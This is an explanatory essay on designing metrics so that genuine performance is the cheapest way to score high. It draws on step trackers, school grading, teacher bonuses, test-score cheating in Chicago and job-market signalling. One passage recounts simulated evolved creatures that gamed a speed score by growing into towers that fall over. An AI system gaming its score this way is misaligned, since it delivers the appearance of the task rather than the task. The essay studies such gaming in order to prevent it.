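# Designing metrics so that genuine performance is the cheapest way to score high

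## What it means for genuine performance to be the cheapest way to score

A metric is a rule that turns observations about a candidate into a score. The evaluator chooses the metric and uses the score to reward or select candidates, as when teachers grade students, regulators certify cars, or breeders choose which hens will have chicks. A candidate can be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. The evaluator wants genuine performance (learning, clean exhaust, eggs), but the score only stands for that, so there is nearly always some way to raise the score without delivering it. Doing so is gaming, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Candidates under pressure drift towards the cheapest way to score high, so the evaluator needs a metric that makes genuine performance that way.

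Step counts can take less effort to fake than to earn. Mint's *Health insurance wellness rewards* describes insurers that collect step counts from customers' apps and wearables and give points towards benefits such as a discount on the next premium. A customer can walk, or copy the man in CBS 58's *Fitbit users find creative hacks to cheat the system*, who put his company-issued tracker in a sock, ran the dryer without heat for an hour and a half and collected 11,000 steps. Walking 11,000 steps at a hundred steps a minute takes almost two hours, while using the dryer takes about a minute of attention. Fortune (2016) reported that other people have attached trackers to hamster wheels, power tools and dogs, and a dog can log between 13,000 and 30,000 steps a day.

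### The cost condition

The insurer's trouble comes down to a comparison of prices. Write C_genuine(s) for the least it costs a candidate to reach a score s by genuine performance alone. Write C_gaming(s) for the least it costs to reach s by any route that involves gaming, including routes that mix gaming with honest effort. The cost condition is then:

C_genuine(s) ≤ C_gaming(s), for every score s that matters.

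Cost here means anything the candidate would rather avoid, such as money, time, effort or the risk of a penalty. Genuine performance has to be the cheapest route only to scores that earn a reward. An insurer that pays out at 10,000 steps needs walking to be the cheapest way to log 10,000 steps, but it doesn't matter whether the same is true of 40,000.

Mixtures of honest effort and faking matter because the first stretch of honest effort is often free. Suppose a woman already walks 4,000 steps a day, and each further thousand takes her ten minutes to walk or eight minutes to fake. Walking the remaining 6,000 steps to reach 10,000 takes 60 minutes, which is less than the 80 minutes needed to fake all 10,000. But she can keep her 4,000 free steps and fake the other 6,000 in 48 minutes, so walking is not the quickest way to reach 10,000. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort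 Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) build their theory around swaps of this kind and prove exactly when some scoring rule can make them unprofitable. They also warn that a metric no candidate can influence is safe from gaming but gives nobody a reason to improve.

The condition can hold for one person and fail for another, because people differ in how hard they find each route. A keen hiker and a man with a bad knee can buy the same gadget at the same price, but walking is much harder for the man with the bad knee, so the same metric can tempt him to cheat but not the hiker. The condition also doesn't guarantee that anyone will take the cheapest route. If the discount isn't worth an hour's walk to most customers, they will neither walk nor cheat.

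### Three levers

An evaluator can make genuine performance cheaper, make gaming dearer, or change what the metric scores.

The American life insurer John Hancock makes genuine performance cheaper, perhaps without thinking of it in these terms. According to KIOS's *Spin to win* (2026), the company's Vitality programme gives policyholders points for healthy behaviour and also discounts fruit, vegetables and advanced screening tests.

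A small experiment illustrates the second lever. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *No more cheating your FitBit* describes a study in which 14 people faked activity while carrying a smartphone, for example by shaking it while sitting in a chair. Software trained only on normal movement identified the true activity with 38 percent accuracy. After the researchers also trained it on the fakes, accuracy rose to 84 percent, and what it learned from one cheat carried over to others. The researchers had to test and retrain the software up to six times as participants changed their methods, which suggests how much upkeep this kind of detection needs. Putting a tracker on a dog still works, because the dog is really walking.

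Evaluators can also make gaming harder by hiding the metric or randomizing it. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, lists both as standard remedies but notes that both sacrifice some fairness or trust. Kleinberg and Raghavan are more skeptical of secrecy because people work out the rule from the decisions it produces, and insiders work it out first.

Changing what the metric scores is the most powerful fix and the easiest to get wrong. An insurer could score blood pressure instead of steps, which would stop people from earning credit by putting a step counter in a dryer. But a new measure can also be easier to game than the old one. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) retells how French colonial officials in Hanoi paid for dead rats in 1902. The piles of corpses became a nuisance, so the officials switched to paying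 for tails, at one cent each once they had opened the scheme to the public. Catchers no longer had to kill a rat to get paid. They could cut off its tail and leave it alive to breed, and tailless rats were soon running about the city. Some residents even farmed rats. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their stock, and the rat population surged.

### Gaming without a cheat

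Gaming can also happen without the intent that the Hanoi breeders had. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures by keeping the high scorers in each generation and varying them at random. One of the oldest stories concerns work that Karl Sims published in 1994. Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, with simple neural networks to drive their joints, in a simulated world with gravity and friction. He wanted them to move across the ground, so he scored each one on its average horizontal speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve clever limbs or a snake-like wriggle, but they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. A falling tower picks up a good deal of speed, and some of them added a somersault to travel further.

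The towers in that simulation won without any motive to cheat, because a tall body that topples is easier to find by chance than a working gait, and selection kept whatever scored well. Lehman and colleagues observe that a loophole in the measure is often simpler to reach than the outcome the experimenter wanted. Sims fixed the metric by giving each creature time to collapse before any movement counted, so a tall body no longer gained speed in the score just by falling over.

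John and colleagues argue that pressure on a score arises when the score has consequences for the candidates and there are many ways to produce it that do nothing for the goal. They add that actions which raise only the score often seem to take less effort than actions which also serve the goal. They expect the danger to grow as systems get more complicated, though they note that nobody has yet tested this rigorously. Pressure does not always end in failure. Sometimes the score has a direct causal link to the goal, so a candidate cannot change one without changing the other. In other cases everyone's score inflates, as school grades have, but the scores can still show who is better than whom.

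### Goodhart, Campbell and the four ways a proxy fails

The British economist Charles Goodhart gave the best-known statement of the problem in 1975. Writing about monetary policy, he said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. Most people now quote a shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The American social scientist Donald Campbell, who by Manheim's account seems to have had the idea first, made the broader claim that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor.

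According to the second half of Campbell's law, using a metric to make decisions tends to corrupt the process it is meant to monitor, so the damage from gaming can go well beyond bad information. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so starts giving marks for questions. The number of questions stops being informative, as Goodhart's law predicts, but the lesson also fills up with pointless questions, and everyone learns less than before.

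Both laws describe a result but not how it comes about. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. They call the measurable stand-in for the goal a proxy.

- Regressional failure happens because any imperfect proxy contains some noise, so an evaluator who selects the highest scores also selects the luckiest candidates.
- Extremal failure happens when selection pushes into a range where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.
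- Causal failure comes from the evaluator's own intervention: an insurer that sends everybody a more sensitive tracker will raise the step counts and improve nobody's health.
- Adversarial failure comes from other parties with goals of their own, such as the man with the dryer.

Making genuine performance the easiest way to score high addresses adversarial failure. It also addresses cases like the falling towers, where selection finds an odd solution because it happens to be easy to reach. It doesn't help when an evaluator confuses cause and effect or when luck affects scores.

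### Why honest scores still mislead

Suppose nobody games the metric. A candidate's score is still quality plus noise, S = Q + N. Assume that quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and that the noise averages zero. If a candidate scores 2 points above average, how good is the candidate likely to be?

The candidate's 2 points above average come from quality and luck combined. Quality (Q) and luck, or noise (N), have the same variance, so on average each contributes half, and the candidate's expected quality is 1 point above average. In general, the expected surplus of quality is the surplus of score multiplied by Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(N)), where Var stands for variance, and this fraction is one half when the variances are equal. If the evaluator averages four independent measurements, the variance of the noise drops to a quarter, the fraction rises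 to 0.8, and the expected quality for a score 2 points above average rises to 1.6 points above average.

This can change which candidate should win. A candidate who scored 2 points above average on a single measurement has an expected surplus of 1. Another whose mean score over four measurements was 1.5 points above average has an expected surplus of 1.2 and is the better choice, though a ranking by raw score puts the first candidate ahead.

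Manheim and Garrabrant call this failure unavoidable, since every inexact metric diverges from the goal at the highest scores. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, think it is probably the easiest of the four to overcome, because an evaluator can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, to work out how far to mark the score down. These views are compatible, because the gap is always there but an evaluator who knows roughly how noisy the metric is can correct for it.

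The correction depends on very large errors being rare, though. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the tail of the error distribution determines whether pushing a metric too far is merely useless for the goal (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harmful to it (the strong form). A tracker that is off by a few hundred steps a day will still put real walkers near the top of the table. If it occasionally logs 30,000 steps by mistake, most of the entries at the top will be mistakes.

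### Seven yardsticks

A metric can meet the cost condition and still be a poor one, because it is slow, say, or wasteful, or blind to half of what the evaluator cares about. Manheim's list of what people want from a metric includes low cost, quick feedback, simplicity, fairness, trust and resistance to corruption. For comparing devices as different as a school exam and a bird's tail, seven yardsticks are useful:

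- The gap is the difference between what it costs a candidate to fake a score and what it costs to earn it.
- Coverage is the share of what the evaluator wants that the metric actually registers.
- Noise is the part of the score that comes from chance or faulty measurement.
- Delay is the time between the performance and a score the evaluator can act on.
- Control is the extent to which the result depends on what the candidate does or is, as opposed to circumstances.
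- Resources burned are the time, money and effort that go into producing or checking the score and do no other good.
- Durability is how well the metric holds up when new technology changes what things cost.

The step counter does badly on most of these. Its coverage is thin because it leaves out diet, sleep and strength training, among many other things that affect health. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a theorem about such gaps. Under the theorem, when resources are limited and the evaluator scores only some goods, maximizing the score drives every unscored good to its lowest possible level.

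Neth shows that scoring only part of what matters need not be disastrous. Suppose two goods, x and y, have a total value of x + y, neither can be negative, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. If an evaluator scores only x, the highest score comes at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. Someone who started with 3 of each falls from a total of 6 to 4.25, while someone who started with 2 of each rises from 4 to 4.25. Similarly, a crude step target may well be an improvement for a person who does no exercise, but an all-round athlete who chases it could end up worse off.

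Step counts are noisy when other movements register as steps. Control is imperfect, since short people take more steps to cover the same distance. Delay depends on the insurer's goal. Step counts are available the same day, but a life insurer wants its customers to live long, and KIOS quotes a geriatrician who thinks it is too early to tell whether rewards programmes achieve that. The step counter wastes few resources, because actually walking is good for the walker. Some costly signals, which are informative because a weak candidate would lose more than they gained by faking them, have no such benefit.

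The worst problem may be that a way of cheating can last. Faking steps by hand is tedious, which gives some protection, but a device can remove the tedium. Boing Boing's *Cheap phone rocker for boosting your daily step count* (2019) describes gadgets that cost about two dollars and rock a phone until its pedometer registers a walk, sold in a market where some Chinese insurers cut premiums for people who consistently reach a daily step count.

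## School tests and course grades

Teachers usually have more than one score for each student. A course grade may combine a test score with a homework score, so a student who wants to fake the grade has to fake both. Kleinberg and Raghavan use a model of a classroom to show that, with the right weights, studying can be the easiest way to get a good grade even when cheating is the easiest way to raise each score on its own.

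### Three ways to spend an hour

The student in the model has a fixed number of hours. Studying raises both the test and homework scores, cheating on the test raises only the test score, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework score. The teacher announces beforehand how much each score will count, and later sees the scores but not how the student spent the time.

Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, an hour of either kind of cheating adds 3 points to one score, and the tenth hour adds as much as the first. Cheating then raises any single score faster than studying does. If only the test counts, a student with ten hours and no scruples will spend all ten cheating on it.

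If the test counts for a share w of the grade and homework counts for the rest, an hour of studying adds 2w + 2(1 − w) = 2 points to the grade, whatever w is. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3w points, and an hour of copying homework adds 3(1 − w).

| Weight on the test | Studying | Cheating on the test | Copying homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
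| 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

An hour of studying raises the grade more than an hour of cheating when the test weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and the two tie at exactly 1/3 or 2/3. At equal weights, ten hours of studying earn a grade of 20, while ten hours of cheating earn 15, however the student divides the cheating time. A grade of 20 takes ten hours of studying or thirteen hours and twenty minutes of cheating, so the cost condition holds. Mixing the two doesn't help the student, because each hour moved from studying to cheating lowers the grade by half a point.

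Studying is the better choice because the same effort raises a student's grade in two ways. Kleinberg and Raghavan apply the same reasoning to a restaurant on a review site such as Yelp. The owner can pay people to write good reviews or to check in at the door, but better food brings in both good reviews and customers. A site that ranks restaurants on a balance of reviews and check-ins gives owners more reason to improve the food.

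If cheating raises scores fast enough, changing the weights can't make studying the better use of a student's time. Suppose an hour of cheating on the test or copying homework now adds 5 points to the corresponding score. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, but a student can get the same points with 24 minutes of cheating on the test and 24 minutes of copying homework, then spend the remaining 12 minutes raising the scores further. The same problem arises under any monotone rule, meaning one under which a higher score never hurts and there is always some score worth raising. Even if the grade is the lower of the two scores, ten hours of studying bring both to 20, while ten hours of cheating, split evenly, bring both to 25.

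An hour of studying adds 2 points to each score. If cheating on the test yields a points an hour and copying yields c, matching that gain takes 2/a + 2/c hours of cheating. The teacher can weight the scores so that cheating raises the grade no faster than studying only if that sum is at least 1. If both kinds of cheating are equally productive, such a weighting exists as long as each yields at most 4 points an hour, twice what studying adds to either score.

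### Why a weighted average is enough

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a version for any number of activities and scores. They define an activity's substitutability as the least total effort, spread over any activities, that raises every score at least as much as one unit of that activity does. It can't exceed 1, because a unit of the activity can always replace itself. If the substitutability of studying is below 1, the student won't study at all under any monotone rule. If it equals 1, spending every hour on studying is a best choice under some weighted average of the scores. So a teacher who can't get students to study with any weighted average can't do it with a more elaborate monotone formula either.

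One half of the proof is the swap in the example. If a combination of activities matches studying on every score in less time, the student chooses that combination and has time left over. The other half uses duality, a theorem about pairs of linked optimization problems. Suppose the teacher chooses how much a point on each score is worth, to make an hour of studying worth as much as possible without making an hour of any activity worth more than 1. By duality, the highest possible value of an hour of studying equals its substitutability.

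Suppose studying yields 4 points an hour. If cheating yields 3, the teacher can give every point a weight of 1/4, so that an hour of studying adds 1 to the grade and an hour of cheating adds 3/4. If cheating yields 5, no weight can exceed 1/5 without letting cheating add more than 1 an hour, and studying can then add at most 0.8.

Most real scores rise more slowly as they approach full marks. The theorem allows for these diminishing returns, which affect which weights work but not whether any exist that do. Suppose that, at the amount of studying the teacher wants, extra work of any kind raises the homework score by only half as much as before. The teacher then has to give homework more weight, and the range of test weights that work shifts from 1/3–2/3 to 1/5–1/2.

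Getting students to do two good activities can be harder than getting them to do either one alone. Suppose an hour of reading practice adds 3 points to a reading score, an hour of maths practice adds 3 to a maths score, and an hour spent on test-taking tricks adds 2 to both. A school can get reading practice by scoring only reading, or maths practice by scoring only maths. It can't get a mixture, because an hour of practice split evenly between the subjects adds 1.5 points to each score, and 45 minutes of tricks adds the same. Kleinberg and Raghavan use this structure to prove that finding the best achievable mixture from a long list of activities is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

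### Knowing what causes learning

The teacher in the model knows which activities produce learning. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, point out that this knowledge is causal and can be hard to obtain. In their terms, a metric encourages improvement if people's responses to it raise their true quality on average, and encourages gaming otherwise.

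Their running example is a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Applicants notice and contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the company ends up with better applicants. But perhaps skilled engineers just tend to contribute more, in which case the extra contributions don't make applicants any more skilled. Past applications would show a correlation between contributions and skill either way. A teacher has the same trouble with homework, because students who do a lot of it may learn from it or may just be more diligent.

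Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who could always design a metric that encourages improvement, whenever one exists, could also discover the direction of cause and effect. Suppose one of two variables, A and B, directly causes the other, but we don't know which. Let B be the quality to improve, and let people change only A. Some metric will lead people to change A in a way that raises B if A causes B, but no metric will if B causes A. Whether the designer succeeds shows the direction, and repeating this for every linked pair gives the whole causal diagram. Observational data generally can't establish these directions, but experiments can. For example, a school could test whether its homework teaches anything by setting it for some classes and not for others.

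A metric can encourage real improvement even if it scores only an effect of quality. A test score, for example, doesn't cause knowledge, but a test can make people study. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which candidates improve under such a metric because raising the cause along with the score takes less effort than raising the score alone. For an exam to be good, then, studying has to cause learning, and it has to take less effort than cheating to raise the mark.

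### Students who start in different places

Kleinberg and Raghavan's result applies to one student, or a class of identical students, who plan perfectly and whose scores don't depend on luck. Real classes are mixed, and *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) describes work by Alon and colleagues in which students differ in how much each activity raises their scores. In that setting, more complicated grading rules can outperform weighted averages.

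Ahmadi and colleagues also describe a version by Harris and colleagues with several rounds of scoring. Learning carries over from one round to the next but gaming doesn't, which lets the evaluator encourage a wider range of good behaviour. A student who learns fractions in September can still use them in May, but a crib sheet for September's quiz is useless by then. Cumulative exams therefore reduce the effort of studying relative to cheating.

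Pass marks motivate only the people near them. If passing is worth ten hours of work to a student and each extra mark takes an hour, anyone more than ten marks short will give up, and anyone already above the line has no reason to do more. *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2020) shows that, as a result, scoring everything that matters can produce less improvement than scoring only part of it. Suppose a college can see two traits that matter equally, and applicants vary widely on the first but are all at the same level on the second. A pass mark on the sum of the two motivates only the few applicants near the line, whereas a pass mark on the second trait alone, set just within reach, gets everyone to improve.

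When candidates can raise their scores only by really improving, it helps to set the pass mark a little high. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) considers an evaluator who doesn't know exactly where the line between qualified and unqualified falls. Suppose the true line is 60 and everyone can gain up to 10 marks by real effort. Any pass mark from 60 to 70 then produces no errors, because everyone who passes is qualified and everyone who was already qualified can pass by working. A pass mark of 57 would let some people pass without becoming qualified. In the paper's tests on three real datasets and an artificial one, cautious classifiers often started with more errors, but their errors fell quickly as candidates improved, sometimes to zero.

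Schools that offer several routes to a diploma have to worry about the easiest one, because each student will take it. Ahmadi and colleagues give an efficient method for choosing which routes to offer so that as many students as possible become qualified and nobody graduates unqualified. If the school tolerates a limited number of unqualified graduates, finding the best set of routes becomes computationally hard.

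### Paying teachers by test scores

When a school pays teachers by results, its tests measure the teachers as well as the students. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over bonuses tied to students' test scores. Supporters thought the bonuses would make teachers work harder. Critics preferred a flat salary because they thought teachers paid by scores would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

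Critics of paying teachers for test scores can be right even when the test is accurate. In the simplest version of the model, a teacher divides attention between tested and untested work and finds both equally tiring. The teacher enjoys working up to a point, so on a flat salary the school still gets some hours of willing work and can ask for a sensible division of them. Once the school adds a bonus for test scores, however small, an hour on tested material pays more than an hour on anything else, so the teacher spends all of it on tested material. If the job is worth nothing without the untested part, the school does best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a homeowner who can measure a builder's punctuality but not the builder's care or courtesy, and the result holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

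In a milder version, the best bonus rate is B₁ − kB₂ if the test measures tested teaching perfectly and the school can't measure untested teaching at all. Here B₁ is the value of an extra unit of tested teaching, B₂ is the value of an extra unit of untested teaching, and k is the amount of untested teaching that each extra unit of tested teaching crowds out. If B₁ = 10 and B₂ = 8, the best rate is 6 when k is 0.5 and zero when k is 1.25. If drilling basic skills makes higher-level teaching easier, k is negative and the best rate is above 10. When teachers dislike risk, noise in the test moves the best rate towards zero.

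This problem is harder than the one facing Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom teacher, who has two scores and an activity that raises both. Here the good activities compete for the same hours, and only one of them affects a score. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting the job where possible. One teacher could teach basic skills and earn large performance bonuses, while another teaches higher-level thinking on a flat salary. The same logic may explain why a magazine pays freelance writers by the word and its staff reporters a fixed wage.

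### Distorted tests and noisy ones

A school that dislikes how a narrow test affects teaching could assess more of what it values, perhaps by having examiners read a portfolio of each student's work, but examiners disagree with one another. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk. Distortion is the gap between the effort a metric rewards and the effort the evaluator values. Risk comes from noise in the metric, which makes pay depend partly on chance.

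Suppose a teacher can put effort into teaching facts and teaching reasoning, and the school values a unit of either at 1. The teacher makes only the effort that is rewarded, and x units of effort on a task impose a burden of x²/2 on the teacher. With perfect information, the school would get one unit of each, worth 2 in total, and the teacher's total burden would be 1, for a net gain of 1.

- A machine-marked test registers only facts but has no noise. The best bonus is 1 per unit of facts, the teacher supplies one unit of facts and no reasoning, and the net gain is 0.5.
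- A portfolio registers both kinds of effort but is noisy. If the bonus rate is b, the teacher's dislike of the gamble costs Rb²/2, where R grows with the noise and with the dislike of risk. The best rate is 2/(2 + R), and the net gain is also 2/(2 + R).

At R = 1 the portfolio yields a gain of 0.67 and beats the test. The two tie at R = 2. At R = 4 the portfolio yields 0.33 and the test is better, even though no reasoning is taught under it. A precise metric can therefore be worse than a noisy one, by an amount that depends on how much noise the candidates can tolerate.

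Distortion also helps explain why a school system might give standardized tests every year without using the scores to set teachers' pay. If pay depended on the scores, teachers would be tempted to teach to the test, and the scores would become less informative, as Goodhart's law predicts. Keeping teachers unsure which topics will count reduces that temptation, but it also makes their pay riskier.

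### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Instead of drilling students, some teachers correct the answers themselves. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography students answers to the statewide test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms in Chicago's public schools each year.

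Jacob and Levitt had the answers that every student in grades 3 to 8 gave to every question on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills from 1993 to 2000, and looked for two kinds of evidence. One was a jump in a class's scores followed by a slump, because students tend to keep gains that come from learning but lose gains that come from someone else filling in their answers. They ranked each class's gain against the others in the same subject, grade and year, on a scale from 0 to 1. If r₁ is this year's rank and r₂ is the rank of the same students' gain next year, the measure is r₁² + (1 − r₂)². A class at 0.5 in both years gets 0.5. A class at 0.95 one year and 0.05 the next gets about 1.8.

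The other evidence came from the students' answers. In one suspect classroom, a large group of students gave identical answers to the same run of questions in the middle of the test. The class had gained 1.7 years' worth of progress in a single year and then slipped back, while a typical class gained about one year each time. Jacob and Levitt also looked for classes whose answers were too alike overall, or alike on just a few questions, and for students who missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

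The combination of a jump in scores and similar answers within a class revealed cheating. Either sign alone can be innocent, since a gifted teacher can produce a jump in scores and a class that has spent a month on one topic may well give similar answers. Across most classes the two signs were almost unrelated, but jumps and slumps in scores were far more common among classes with the most suspicious answers. When Jacob and Levitt shuffled students into imaginary classes at random, the method found little cheating. The true rate is probably higher than their estimate, because the method can't detect a teacher who allows extra time, and it missed many moderate cases that they simulated by altering answers.

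Teachers seem to have weighed the effort of cheating against what they stood to gain. After Chicago raised the stakes in 1996, particularly for low-achieving students, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in the others. It was less common in mixed-grade classrooms, where tampering is harder because students take two different exams at once, and in classes with many special education or bilingual students whose scores didn't count in the official results.

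The school system then let the researchers test the method on new cases. In spring 2002 its chief executive, Arne Duncan, invited them to help choose about 120 classrooms for a retest, as Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, report. They picked five groups:

- classes with big gains and suspicious answers
- classes with suspicious answers but no big gains, where a weak teacher might have been covering up
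- four classes that anonymous informants had accused
- classes with big gains and ordinary answers
- classes drawn at random from the rest

Three to four weeks after the original test, specially trained staff gave these classes a different version of it and kept the answer sheets under guard. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms the method had marked as suspect. The classes with big gains but ordinary answers kept almost all their gains, and so did the randomly chosen ones. The school system opened investigations into 29 classrooms. Jacob and Levitt wrote that they knew of only one case in the previous decade in which the system had disciplined anyone for this kind of cheating.

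A drop on a retest doesn't by itself prove cheating. The Chicago Reporter quotes the system's chief accountability officer as saying that students rarely do as well the second time, when the result doesn't count for them. But the comparison classes' scores held up even though those students had no more reason to try hard than students in the suspect classes, so the difference between the groups is strong evidence that the method works. The budget was a bigger limitation. The researchers believed about 200 classrooms were cheating each year, but the city could afford to retest only 120, including the comparison classes.

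When teachers alter scores, they may also harm their students. *Do the Cheated Ever Prosper?* reports some evidence that students whose teachers altered their scores in middle school were more likely to drop out of high school than similar students whose scores were not altered.

### Gains that don't carry over

A test score can overstate what a student knows even when nobody cheats. In a passage from his book *Measuring Up* that Kleinberg and Raghavan quote, the education researcher Daniel Koretz distinguishes seven ways of preparing students for a test. Advocates of high-stakes testing hope for three of them: more effective work, more teaching and harder work. The other four are reallocation (moving time towards tested subjects), alignment (matching lessons to what the test covers), coaching on the details of a particular test, and cheating. Reallocation and alignment can be good or bad,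 depending on what gets dropped.

Researchers can measure the inflation with an audit test, a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared for. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (Koretz, Linn, Dunbar and Shepard, 1991) describes an audit in a large school district that had replaced one commercial test with a similar one. Third graders' average maths score fell by about half a school year after the switch, then returned to its earlier level over the next few years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of classes, which scored about half a school year below the students who had taken it when it was the official test. Most of the improvement was therefore specific to the new test.

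Jacob and Levitt cite studies showing that much of the gain under high-stakes testing is specific to the test in use. Their own retest couldn't have detected this because it was another version of the Iowa test, so a class that had practised only Iowa-style questions would have kept its gains. An audit test should therefore differ in both format and questions, and a school that wants to use one every year has to keep teachers from preparing for it.

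### Pay for percentile

School systems reuse question formats partly because they want to compare this year's scores with last year's. Barlevy and Neal (2012), in *Pay for Percentile*, propose a bonus that doesn't need that comparison. At the start of the year, the school system matches each student with students elsewhere who have similar past scores and similar classmates. At the end of the year, everyone takes the same test, and the system calculates the share of the matched group that each student outscored. A teacher whose three students outscored 70, 55 and 40 percent of their groups averages 55 percent, and the bonus rises in proportion to that average.

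Only the order of the scores matters, so the test can change completely from one year to the next. Old papers become a poor guide to the new test, and coaching on them loses most of its value. In the classroom model, this lowers the number of points that an hour of coaching brings without changing the number that an hour of studying brings. The scheme also has no pass mark, so a teacher gains as much from moving a weak student up ten places as from moving a strong one. Because the matched students started at the same level, teachers aren't at a disadvantage when they take on struggling classes.

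It doesn't stop teachers from filling in students' answers, and the untested parts of education are as exposed to neglect as they were in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Since one teacher's gain is another's loss, colleagues could also have a reason not to help each other, which is a good argument for drawing the comparison students from other schools.

Field trials of pay for percentile have given mixed results. Loyalka and colleagues (2019), in *Pay by Design*, randomly assigned teachers in 216 schools in western China to different bonus schemes. Pay for percentile did better than bonuses based on a class's average score or average gain, and students of all levels benefited. In rural Uganda, Gilligan and colleagues found that it reduced dropout but didn't raise maths scores overall, only in schools that had textbooks. In Tanzania, Mbiti, Romero and Schipper compared it with a simpler bonus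 for each student who reached one of several proficiency levels. Both schemes raised scores, and the simpler one did at least as well, so a bonus that teachers can understand may be preferable even if it is less sound in theory.

### When copying costs almost nothing

Language models have made copying homework faster in Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example. Suppose a chatbot raises the return on copying from 3 points an hour to 20, while cheating on the test still yields 3. Students can then gain the 2 points that an hour of studying adds to each score with about 46 minutes of cheating (2/3 + 2/20 of an hour), so no weighting of the two scores will make them study. The teacher has to make cheating on the test harder. If supervision cuts its return to 1 point an hour, students will study again, provided that the test counts for at least 90 percent of the grade.

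Homework was losing its value as evidence before chatbots arrived. *Fewer Students Are Benefiting from Doing Their Homework* (Glass and Kang, 2020) followed more than 2,000 students in college courses at Rutgers University over eleven years. In 2008, 14 percent did worse on exam questions than on the matching homework. By 2017 the figure was 55 percent, and Glass and Kang attributed the change largely to students copying answers.

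Chatbots made the copying quicker and harder to spot. In *A Real-World Test of Artificial Intelligence Infiltration of a University Examinations System* (2024), Scarfe and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading and submitted the answers under the names of invented students. The markers, who didn't know about the experiment, failed to flag 94 percent of the submissions and on average gave them higher marks than real students got.

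Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, measured how chatbots affect learning in a trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who could use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 during maths practice did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without the chatbot. Students who used a version instructed to give hints instead of answers did 127 percent better in practice than those without a chatbot, and about as well on the exam.

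## Job applications before and after AI writing tools

Employers usually read cover letters only to find out which applicants are already good, whereas teachers grade homework partly to make students study. A cover letter therefore helps an employer only if good applicants write better ones than weak applicants do. A letter tailored to a particular job used to be fair evidence that the applicant was capable and interested, because writing it took some effort, but AI tools now produce such letters in seconds.

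### Spence's model of schooling

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how an activity can reveal ability without improving it. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and schooling doesn't change what they're worth. Employers can't tell the two groups apart, but they can see how much schooling each worker has. An amount y of schooling costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2, perhaps because they find schoolwork easier.

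Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a required level of schooling, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Schooling short of y* brings no extra pay, and neither does schooling beyond it, so each worker chooses either y* or none.

- A less productive worker ends up with 2 − y* after schooling and 1 without it, and so stays out if y* is above 1.
- A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y*/2 after schooling and 1 without it, and so enrols if y* is below 2.

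Any required level between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two kinds of worker. At 1.5, a less productive worker would be left with 0.5 after enrolling and is better off staying out, while a more productive worker is left with 1.25 and is better off enrolling. Employers then find that schooled workers are worth 2, so they have no reason to change what they pay.

The example works because the signal, schooling, costs the more productive workers less. If a new tool lowered that cost to the same amount for both groups, any required level high enough to keep the less productive workers out would keep the more productive ones out too. A fall in costs that preserved the ratio between the groups would do less harm. If schooling became ten times cheaper for everyone, employers could require ten times as much of it, and any level between 10 and 20 would separate the workers.

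A signal like this can also be bad for everybody. Suppose two thirds of the workers are worth 2. If nobody went to school, employers would pay everyone the average, about 1.67. With a required level of 1, the more productive workers take home 1.5 after the cost of schooling and the less productive get 1, so both do worse than they would with no signal at all. (Whether an honest signal has to be wasteful is a separate question, which biologists have studied in animals.)

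### A minute and a half of writing

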